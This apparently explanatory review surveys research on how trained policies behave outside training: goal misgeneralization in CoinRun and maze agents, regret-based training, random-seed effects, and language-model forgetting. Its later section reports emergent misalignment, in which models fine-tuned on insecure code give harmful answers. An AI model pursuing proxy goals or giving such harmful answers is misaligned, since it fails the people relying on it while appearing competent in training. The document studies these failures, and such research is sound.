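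In another experiment, the quadcopter did well from unseen positions to the side of its training positions. A quadcopter falling straight down doesn't visit those positions, so the states visited in training can't explain the result on their own. How a linear controller does in an unseen state depends on whether the visited states span that state's direction. A neural network can apply what it learned to states outside that span, and Razin and colleagues note that nonlinear systems still lack a suitable measure of exploration.

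### Choosing where to start

The theory suggests training from states that take the uncontrolled system in as many directions as possible. In a linear system with known A, this is easy to check by computing x₀, Ax₀, A²x₀ and so on for each candidate starting state. As a next step, Razin and colleagues propose developing algorithms that select the starting states for training.

Later work has addressed related questions, but not the regulator itself. *CACTO-BIC* (2026) presents a method for training controllers that explores more effectively by favoring starting states in regions where the policy has most room to improve. It does not directly test control from unseen starts. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) hypothesizes that a network's architecture and initial weights determine how it explores in the earliest episodes, before it has learned anything. This early exploration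 could matter long afterward, since in the swapping system the whole difference between an error ratio of 1 and one of 0.25 came from the first episode.

The training method can also have a large effect. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents that follow instructions in small grid worlds by starting them in a different room. The pretrained policy had visited these new rooms when its actions were made more random, and the task often required a very different strategy from there. When the task was to go to an object, the pretrained policy succeeded 30 percent of the time. Further training with PPO lowered the rate to 21 percent, while training with a version of PPO designed to keep the agent's attempts diverse raised it to 61 percent. When the task was to pick up an object, the corresponding rates were 15, 13 and 33 percent. The agents may also have performed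 differently from their usual starts, so the gap may not come purely from a choice among equally good policies.

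## Mazes in which the informative training levels are rare

Training left some of the linear controller's behavior unconstrained because the system stopped visiting the relevant states. Training also constrains behavior only weakly in states that are still visited, but rarely, because a mistake there lowers the average return so little that a policy can keep making it and still be near-optimal.

### What a rare mistake costs

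By the performance difference formula, a policy falls short of the best return by the sum of w(s) × gap(s) over all states, so a mistake costs its gap multiplied by the visit weight of its state. (Most papers work with the *advantage*, which in this case is the gap with a minus sign.)

The formula comes from the same cancellation that makes potential-based shaping harmless. The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) adds up differences in value along an episode. With the best achievable values V\*, the sum is

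[V\*(s₀) − r₀ − γV\*(s₁)] + γ[V\*(s₁) − r₁ − γV\*(s₂)] + … = V\*(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + …)

Every value after V\*(s₀) cancels. Each bracket equals, on average, the gap of the action taken, and the right side is the best return minus the return received. Averaging over episodes gives the formula.

*Beyond No Regret* (2021) derives the loss the other way around, for episodes of fixed length. It multiplies the optimal policy's visit weights by what the agent would gain from taking one optimal action before returning to its own policy. Both versions give the same loss. For the agent in the six-state problem that goes up and then waits in A forever, the first version gave 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. In the second, the optimal policy has a weight of 0.9 in A, and going once instead of waiting forever would gain 1, so the loss is again 0.9.

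Suppose each training episode takes place in a new maze. A piece of cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 percent of the mazes and elsewhere in the rest. A mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. Ignoring discounting, a mouse that always goes to the corner gets the full reward when the cheese is there and none when it isn't, so its average return is only 0.01 below the maximum. If the cheese is always elsewhere after training, the mouse's average return is 1 below the maximum, a shortfall a hundred times as large.

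The rare mazes, those with the cheese elsewhere, have a small weight under every policy because the mouse doesn't choose its maze. In the six-state problem, more random actions would take the agent to B more often, but here no action leads from one maze to another. The rare mazes supply only 1 percent of the episodes behind each update, so they push the policy in the right direction only weakly. The outcome can therefore depend on how long training runs and how noisy its updates are.

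### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the share of informative levels in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right end. When they later placed the coin at random, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent remains competent in the new situation but pursues a proxy goal, here going right.

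Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the end got it in 59 percent of test levels, only 3.6 percentage points more than a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random. Even that difference may just come from avoiding monsters and lava. If 2 percent of training levels were like these test levels, such an agent would miss the coin in only about 0.8 percent of its training levels. Yet in the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a 2 percent share was enough for training to mostly correct the behavior.

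In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues spread the coin evenly over only the rightmost 20 percent of the level during training, and the resulting agent could still find coins anywhere. Correcting the agent this way was harder in a maze with cheese in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

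Other proxy goals besides going right also fit the training levels. PPO trains a value estimate alongside the policy, and in CoinRun this estimate was highest just before the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Yet when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. The same training run had given the policy and the value estimate different proxies.

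### Three kinds of maze

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) tested shares of informative levels much smaller than 2 percent and looked for a training method that makes better use of those levels. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still lose true reward, and write α for the share of training levels that are distinguishing.

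The three environments adapt mazes by Langosco and colleagues, including one that separated color from shape. Each is a 13-by-13 grid in which every square has a 25 percent chance of being a wall. The agent sees the entire maze and can take at most 128 steps.

| Environment | True reward | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 1 for reaching the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese in a random place |
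| Cheese on a Dish | 1 for reaching the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | 1 for each chest opened, which uses up a key | collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the dish maze, touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first can no longer get the cheese. With many keys and few chests, an agent that collects every key wastes time on keys it can't use.

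The paper proves that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is at most ε, some policy within ε of the best in training pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level. The proof is essentially the calculation for the mouse above. Whether training produces such a policy depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

### Training on average return

The standard method draws new mazes from a fixed distribution and trains the agent with PPO to maximize its average return. The researchers tried values of α from 0.001 to 10 percent, as well as 0 and 100 percent, and tested the agents in distinguishing levels.

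In the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, agents pursued the proxy goal until α reached about 10 percent. In the dish maze, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this.

Low scores in the test could also mean that the agents were lost in unfamiliar mazes. To check, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how well the agents did in ordinary levels and how often they achieved the proxy goal in distinguishing levels. In both cheese environments, agents did well in ordinary levels at every value of α. Where they failed to get the cheese in distinguishing levels, they reliably reached the corner or the dish instead. The proxy goal is hard to define in Keys and Chests, so the evidence there is less direct. The researchers counted the keys that agents carried, since an agent can't use more than three.

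The agents saw many informative mazes. Under the training settings, a run of 200 million steps draws about 1.6 million mazes, so at α = 1 percent, roughly 16,000 had the cheese in a random place. A mouse that ignored the cheese in those mazes would have lost up to 1 percent of its reward, about as much as the CoinRun agent lost when 2 percent of its levels were informative. Training largely corrected the behavior in CoinRun but not in the corner maze, so the size of the loss alone does not predict the outcome.

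Longer training helped a little. In the dish maze with α = 0.1 percent, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than most of the alternative methods did in 200 million.

### How regret magnifies rare levels

The alternative is to minimize the largest *regret*. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return in that level minus the return the policy gets. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of zero when the cheese is in the corner and close to 1 when the cheese is far from the mouse's route. At α = 1 percent, the mouse's average regret is at most about 0.01, but its largest regret is close to 1 however rare the distinguishing mazes are.

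In practice, a procedure called the *adversary* searches for high-regret levels to train on. The simpler of the two versions tested, robust prioritized level replay, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 256 new mazes from the training distribution and run the current policy in them without updating it.
2. Estimate the policy's regret in each maze.
3. Add the mazes with the highest estimates to a store of 4,096, replacing those with lower ones.
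4. In about one round out of three, skip these steps and instead train the policy on mazes from the store, favoring those with high regret, then update their estimates.

At α = 0.1 percent, fewer than one batch in four contains a distinguishing maze. But as long as the mouse goes to the corner, such a maze has a regret near 1 and stays in the store, while ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner drop out. The mouse therefore trains on it far more often than it would by sampling from the training distribution alone. Once the mouse learns to find the cheese in that maze, the regret falls and other mazes replace it.

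The other version, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored mazes. In the main experiments, it made 12 small changes to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. These edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make many distinguishing mazes by editing an existing one, but it couldn't make one from an ordinary maze.

Both versions require the best possible return in each maze, and the researchers compared two ways of getting it. The *practical estimate* is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that maze. The *exact solution* comes from a program that solves the maze, which for Keys and Chests means comparing 21,600 orders of collecting the objects.

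| Environment | Random seeds | Training steps | Share needed with average return | Regret-based training | ACCEL with exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 8 | 200 million | about 10% | all versions work at 1%, some at lower shares | works down to 0.001% |
| Cheese on a Dish | 3 | 200 million | about 1% | works at lower shares than average return | works down to 0.001% |
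| Keys and Chests | 5 | 400 million | about 10% | mixed: ACCEL with the practical estimate does worse than average return | works down to 0.001% |

The smallest nonzero share the researchers tested was 0.001 percent, or about 16 distinguishing mazes from the training distribution in a run of 200 million steps. ACCEL with the exact solution could edit these few mazes to make more, while average-return training had failed in the corner maze with a thousand times as many distinguishing mazes.

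Every other regret-based version also failed when the share was low enough, and replay with the practical estimate was the least robust overall. Successful training could also leave gaps. The researchers took one policy from each setting in the corner maze and tested it with the cheese in 122 different positions in that maze. Some policies handled most positions but failed in a few.

Regret-based runs in the two cheese environments took about 80 minutes instead of 40 because the adversary needs extra episodes to find its mazes. The number of steps used to update the policy was the same. The extra episodes do not explain the advantage of regret-based training at very low shares of informative levels, because average-return training still fell short there after 1.5 billion steps.

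### What regret-based training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible loses at most ε under any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in deployment. Since the agent sees the entire maze, one policy can be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best under every mix must have a maximum regret within ε of the smallest possible.

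The theorem assumes an adversary that can choose any level, but a real one can train the agent only on levels that it can find or make. When α is zero, the training distribution has no distinguishing levels, so pursuing the proxy goal doesn't lower average return, and replay has no such levels to repeat more often. ACCEL with its usual edits also fails. But when its edits could move the cheese at random, it filled its store with distinguishing mazes and prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal, but has to let the adversary vary whatever separates it from the true goal, which here is the cheese's position.

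Copying rare mazes also matters. In another variant, the edits reset the cheese's position, placing it in the corner with probability 1 − α, so an edited copy of a distinguishing maze was usually an ordinary one. This variant did worse than the main version.

If an agent has never reached the cheese in some maze, the practical estimate of regret takes the best possible return there to be zero, so the maze appears to have no regret. This problem was worse in Keys and Chests, where an agent is unlikely to open three scattered chests by chance. The poor estimates misled the adversary, and because ACCEL can edit levels, it chose worse ones than simple replay did.

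Estimating regret is still better than looking for the levels with the lowest return. When an adversary looked for low-return levels in the corner maze, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in around 80 percent of the stored mazes for most values of α, compared with 18 percent of ordinary generated mazes. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels. An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy can do better there, so an adversary with good regret estimates discards it.

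The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two doors, and the mouse has one try and no clue which door is right. Every policy then has a regret of at least 0.5 for one of the two positions, so a regret of up to 0.5 elsewhere would not raise the maximum. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, 2024) point out that once the agent reaches this limit in all levels, the adversary samples only levels where the agent can't reduce its regret any further. Learning then stalls, even if the agent could still improve in other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective along the lines Beukman and colleagues propose could address this.

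They also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. If a designer had never thought about cheese outside the corner and the reward function was wrong there, giving those levels more weight in training would push the agent toward the wrong behavior.

### The same mazes with a different encoding

The 1 percent threshold in the dish maze depends partly on how the researchers encoded the agent's input. The network receives a stack of grids of zeros and ones. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. The researchers repeated the dish grid to favor the proxy goal and make the failure easier to study.

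With only one grid for the dish, agents trained on average return were fairly likely to go for the cheese even at small values of α. Extra grids made these agents much more likely to go for the dish, although the grids added no information and did not change the reward or the mazes. The regret-based methods performed about equally well with any number of grids.

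## Maze agents that differ only in their random seed

In the dish maze, repeating one grid of the input changed which object agents went for. In a related maze, researchers varied only the random seed, keeping the input, reward and algorithm fixed, and some agents still went for a different object.

The experiments started from a result by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then tested it in mazes with no yellow line, only a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach it.

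Every training maze had one object, a yellow line, so an agent could earn the full reward by looking for either the color or the shape. Langosco and colleagues reported consistent behavior across several random seeds, which suggested that agents of this kind generalize by color rather than shape.

### A smaller maze and a hundred seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent in the original test could often see only one of the two objects, which weakened the test. The agent sees a picture shrunk from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20 percent of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

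In a simpler version, every maze is a 5-by-5 grid and all objects have pure colors. The mazes have no dead ends, so an agent never has to cross one object to reach the other. A training run took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train more than 1,000 agents.

Most experiments used 100 agents, each trained with PPO for 10 million steps. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 new mazes containing two objects, and reaching either one ended the episode.

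*Preference* is the share of these mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To measure how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so they count 80 percent as a full preference.

*Competence* is the average number of steps the agent takes to reach an object. A trained agent needs about 4, and a randomly moving one about 96. If an agent still needs only about 4 steps when the objects are unfamiliar, it can still navigate, so its choice of object reflects a preference rather than confusion.

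Most of the first 100 agents, like the original one, strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line and stayed competent, but several had no preference. The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line, while others still went for the gem, and most agents in both groups remained competent. If agents simply valued color over shape, a green line should have been no more attractive than a red one.

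### Which color channel the agents used

The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together without blue. On a black background, the objects appear in these channels:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
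| Green line | invisible | visible |

In training, a network can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel and earn the same reward. A network that uses only the green channel can't detect a red line, so in a test with a yellow gem and a red line, it goes to the gem. If the line is green instead, the network detects both objects, and shape can affect its choice. For a network that uses only the red channel, the results of the two tests are reversed.

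To check this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. Because both options were lines, shape couldn't affect the choice, so the test was a fairly direct measure of which channel an agent relied on. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

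This measure predicted much of the apparent preference for color over shape. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In a linear regression, the first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a weaker fit than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as color.

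The backgrounds probably explain why so many of the first agents preferred the gem. The original maze's textures are spread unevenly across the three channels, so the line may have been easier to find in one channel than in another. Black backgrounds made the results for red and green lines against the gem much more alike. Gray backgrounds removed the difference, as the researchers had expected, though more agents lost competence.

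### One agent in 512

White is visible in all three channels, so a white line gives the network even more ways to solve the same task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, then tested each on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair.

Some agents had preferences that no other agent shared. Agent-439, named after its random seed, was the only highly competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 strongly liked purple lines, and did worse than a randomly moving agent when each of the two lines appeared in only one color channel. Two others had trained on a white line but did not prefer it to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.

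The researchers searched for unusual agents with several statistical tools, and some agents are bound to stand out in a search that wide. But Agent-439's preference is not a measurement error, because with 1,000 test mazes the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. The frequency of such agents is much less certain, since one case in 512 is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Even if the rate is exactly 1 in 512, a study with 100 seeds would have only an 18 percent chance of including such an agent.

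This also explains how the original finding could look consistent. If nine in ten agents prefer the gem, there is a 59 percent chance that five training runs will all show that preference, and those runs would contain no evidence of the exceptions.

### What could have been predicted

Someone who knew how the input encodes color could have predicted that agents might split by channel. If they also knew the distribution of colors in the background textures, they could have guessed that the split would be uneven. Ramanauskas and Şimşek developed this explanation after seeing the first results, but its later predictions about black and gray backgrounds were correct.

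It also failed in one case, with agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red channel, so the agents should have had no other channel to use, and the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. But when they offered 100 such agents a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between the two. The researchers do not know why. Training may have done little to determine how the network would react to an object in the green channel, because the goal had never appeared there.

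Other results for the agents trained on a red line are just as puzzling. When they could choose between a red line and a blue or green one, they sometimes reached the red line first in more than 80 percent of mazes, more often than accidental steps should allow. They may have been avoiding the other line, perhaps because it looked like a wall. One agent competently went to a blue line when the alternative was green, although it had never had a reason to seek blue.

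The account gives only probabilities for how an individual agent will choose. Agents with full training reward and equal competence chose differently, so neither measure shows which channel a network uses. The best predictor was another test outside training, the choice between a red and a green line. Repeating the run with the same random seed would also give the answer, as with the racetrack planner, but that amounts to running the experiment.

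### Equal test scores, different behavior

Researchers in supervised learning had already described this problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models can behave very differently on other data, and the usual test score is no basis for choosing between them.

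One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.1 per day, but the first epidemic peaks with about 6 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30 percent. A program that fits the early data will return one of these pairs or another that fits equally well, depending on where its search begins.

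D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of how well it would do on altered images compared with the other copies.

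They also fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions came from five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tuning runs each. Their scores all had correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 with human judgments. But the versions differed widely in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

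D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data are biased so that a model must use a misleading feature to get the best score. In those cases, repeated training runs should have the same flaw. If runs with equal scores behave differently, the training data did not force the flaw, and a model without it may score just as well. The maze results are an example of underspecification, because agents earned no more by using the green channel than by using the red one.

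### Identical behavior from different networks

Judging by their returns and episode lengths, the agents trained on a yellow line behaved alike in training. By contrast, in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) proved that the policies they studied behaved identically before comparing the policies' internals.

The *Rashomon effect* occurs when several models fit the same data equally well but account for it in different ways. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*. The statistician Leo Breiman brought it into statistical modeling in 2001, according to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). Gross and colleagues define the effect more strictly for policies, requiring that two policies be trained on the same data and behave identically but rely on input features to different degrees.

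Their environment is a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy, recorded its action in every state of the five-job problem, and trained 100 neural networks with different random seeds to copy those actions. A program then followed each network's choices from the starting state and listed every state the taxi could reach, with the probability of each transition. Two policies with the same list behave identically however the random events turn out, as do the eight policies in the six-state problem that go up and move on from A.

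Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed all five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine groups, and all of them failed at least some of the time. Gross and colleagues then measured how strongly each input feature affected the output of the 82 successful networks. The ranking of the features differed between networks, though often only slightly. For example, the taxi's fuel level affected the output more than its horizontal position in some networks and less in others.

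They then selected five of the successful policies with different rankings and asked each to complete more than five jobs. The table gives each policy's chance of completing all of them.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
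| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The sixth job takes the taxi into states not in the training data, so testing on five jobs could not have shown which policy would perform best. Gross and colleagues conclude that a majority vote is better than picking one policy at random. That holds for six and seven jobs, but with eight jobs the vote always fails, while policy 2 sometimes succeeds.

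They also considered a policy that may take any action at least one of the five would choose. Some way of choosing among those actions completes all ten jobs, but finding it requires a further search with a model of the environment, so a taxi company couldn't use the result directly.

These policies learned by copying actions, so the experiment shows how random seeds affect policies trained on identical data, but it doesn't directly test training on reward. It also doesn't show that the different rankings caused the different results. Gross and colleagues leave open how a policy's ranking relates to the changes it can handle, so no one can yet use the rankings to decide which of the 82 policies to trust.

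### Do language models vary as much?

Few groups can afford to train a large language model many times. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small ones, using ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on benchmarks was similar across seeds, but agreement on individual questions was only moderate, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). If answers were spread evenly over four options, two runs with a κ of 0.5 would give the same answer to five questions in eight.

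Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Someone watching the training could have noticed a problem. But Agent-439 was highly competent, so its score would not have revealed one.

Larger models may vary less across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the next-word predictions of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the predictions of larger models became more similar again, while those of the smallest never did. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, as one would expect if training constrains behavior most where it has the most examples.

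Both studies mostly concern the kind of text the models trained on. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested models on inputs less like their training data. They trained small transformers on additions of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, then tested them on 40-digit additions. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

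They found similar clusters in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, each time training it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version learned to answer in the required format and others did not, while all 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned it. The larger version's runs split in the same way when the share of questions was lower, so greater size reduced the amount of data needed for consistent results but did not remove the variation.

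When fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained model, that model seems to affect behavior more than the seed does. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to how a question is framed, in two models with 7 and 11 billion parameters. The biases varied somewhat across three fine-tuning seeds, but their overall pattern depended mainly on the pretrained model.

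The evidence on the largest models comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, with two seeds for each. They compared every model with a copy trained on secure code and scored both for alignment from 0 to 10.

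| Model | Drop in alignment, first seed | Drop in alignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The remaining seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. A significant result with only one seed doesn't prove that the seeds differ, because the two drops may lie within each other's margin of error. The timing also varied between seeds. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant drop was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

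Some of this behavior may be predictable before fine-tuning begins. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterward. They also tried different learning schedules to find runs with equally good training loss but better alignment, and found no strong examples. This search over schedules does not rule out finding such a run with a different seed.

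The mazes may exaggerate how much depends on chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that real images rarely contain pure colors and that their simplified environment may be too uniform for agents to learn anything general about objects. They expect agents trained on richer images to show a genuine preference between color and shape. But studies of large models use too few seeds to detect rare outliers. If one training run in 512 produced an unusual preference, a study with two seeds would have a 0.4 percent chance of including such a run.

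## Fine-tuned language models that stay close to their starting model

A language model usually begins reinforcement learning with behaviors learned in earlier training, whereas a maze agent begins with random weights that change with the seed. If reinforcement learning changed the language model's behaviors only as much as the reward required, we could predict much of the finished model's behavior from the starting model, including its behavior on inputs that training never used.

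In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that, of the many policies that solve a new task, *on-policy* training favors those with a small KL divergence from the starting model. In on-policy training, a model learns from answers it has just generated itself. The paper compares this with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example answers from another source.

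### Five correct labels for every even digit

The paper's smallest experiment, ParityMNIST, uses pictures of handwritten digits. The network has to output a digit, and any digit with the same parity as the pictured one counts as correct. For a picture of a 6, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all earn the full reward, and so does any split of probability among them.

Suppose the starting network gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 for this picture and each odd digit 0.02. The table compares three policies that have reduced the probability of each odd digit to 0.001, so all three are correct 99.5 percent of the time. KL(start, tuned) averages over the starting network's labels, and KL(tuned, start) averages over the fine-tuned network's labels.

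| Labels given to the picture | KL(start, tuned) | KL(tuned, start) |
|---|---|---|
| almost always 0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| all five even digits, equally often | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For supervised fine-tuning, Shenfeld and colleagues used two sets of labels like those in the first two rows. In one set, they labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. In the other, they labeled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5 at random. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded any digit with the correct parity.

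Before fine-tuning, they had trained the network on 500 digit pictures, each labeled with a random digit of the correct parity, and 500 clothing pictures from FashionMNIST. An extra input indicated which task each picture belonged to. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much its accuracy on clothing fell.

### Forgetting happens in unvisited states

Researchers call such a loss of earlier skills *catastrophic forgetting*. Fine-tuning includes no clothing pictures, so they are unvisited states. The network's accuracy on them changes only because fine-tuning alters parameters that both tasks share.

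Forgetting is an incomplete measure of behavior outside training, because a network could replace one wrong answer with another, or a language model could adopt a different tone, without losing accuracy.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran about 500 fine-tuning runs per method, counting intermediate checkpoints, and measured KL(start, tuned) on the digits only. A quadratic curve in this divergence predicted how much the networks forgot about clothing with an R² of 0.96. The two sets of supervised labels led to different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but their results lay on the same curve. KL(tuned, start) gave an R² of 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved gave at most 0.58.

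Training longer or at a higher learning rate may make a network both move farther and forget more, which could explain some of this fit. To test the explanation more directly, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed *oracle labels*. For each picture, they took the starting network's own probabilities, removed the incorrect labels, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and drew a label. For the 6 above, each even digit would have a probability of 0.2. Of all the ways to label the pictures correctly, this one requires the smallest change from the starting network.

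In ParityMNIST, supervised fine-tuning on oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A network trained on labels from a network that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The labels a network learns to give therefore matter more in ParityMNIST than the training method. The oracle result also means that reinforcement learning ended near, but not at, the optimal policy closest to the starting model.

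### Language models and a robot

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot controller with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The example answers for supervised fine-tuning came from other models, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics.

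The reinforcement learning runs on language models used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, programming and following instructions. They tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

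With reinforcement learning, the old skills stayed nearly constant as performance on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning, they declined, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. Even a small gain there came with a large loss of old skills. On the chemistry questions, supervised fine-tuning produced the same kind of trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The link between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker than in ParityMNIST, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of both quantities. They also compared how models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change from the starting model, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the one trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56, although both did about equally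 well on the new task.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain this. It uses the model's own answers, and it actively discourages incorrect ones. To separate the two, the researchers trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Method | Source of the answers | Discourages incorrect answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | current model | yes | low |
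| 1–0 Reinforce | current model | no | low |
| SimPO | other models | yes | high |
| Supervised fine-tuning | other models | no | high |

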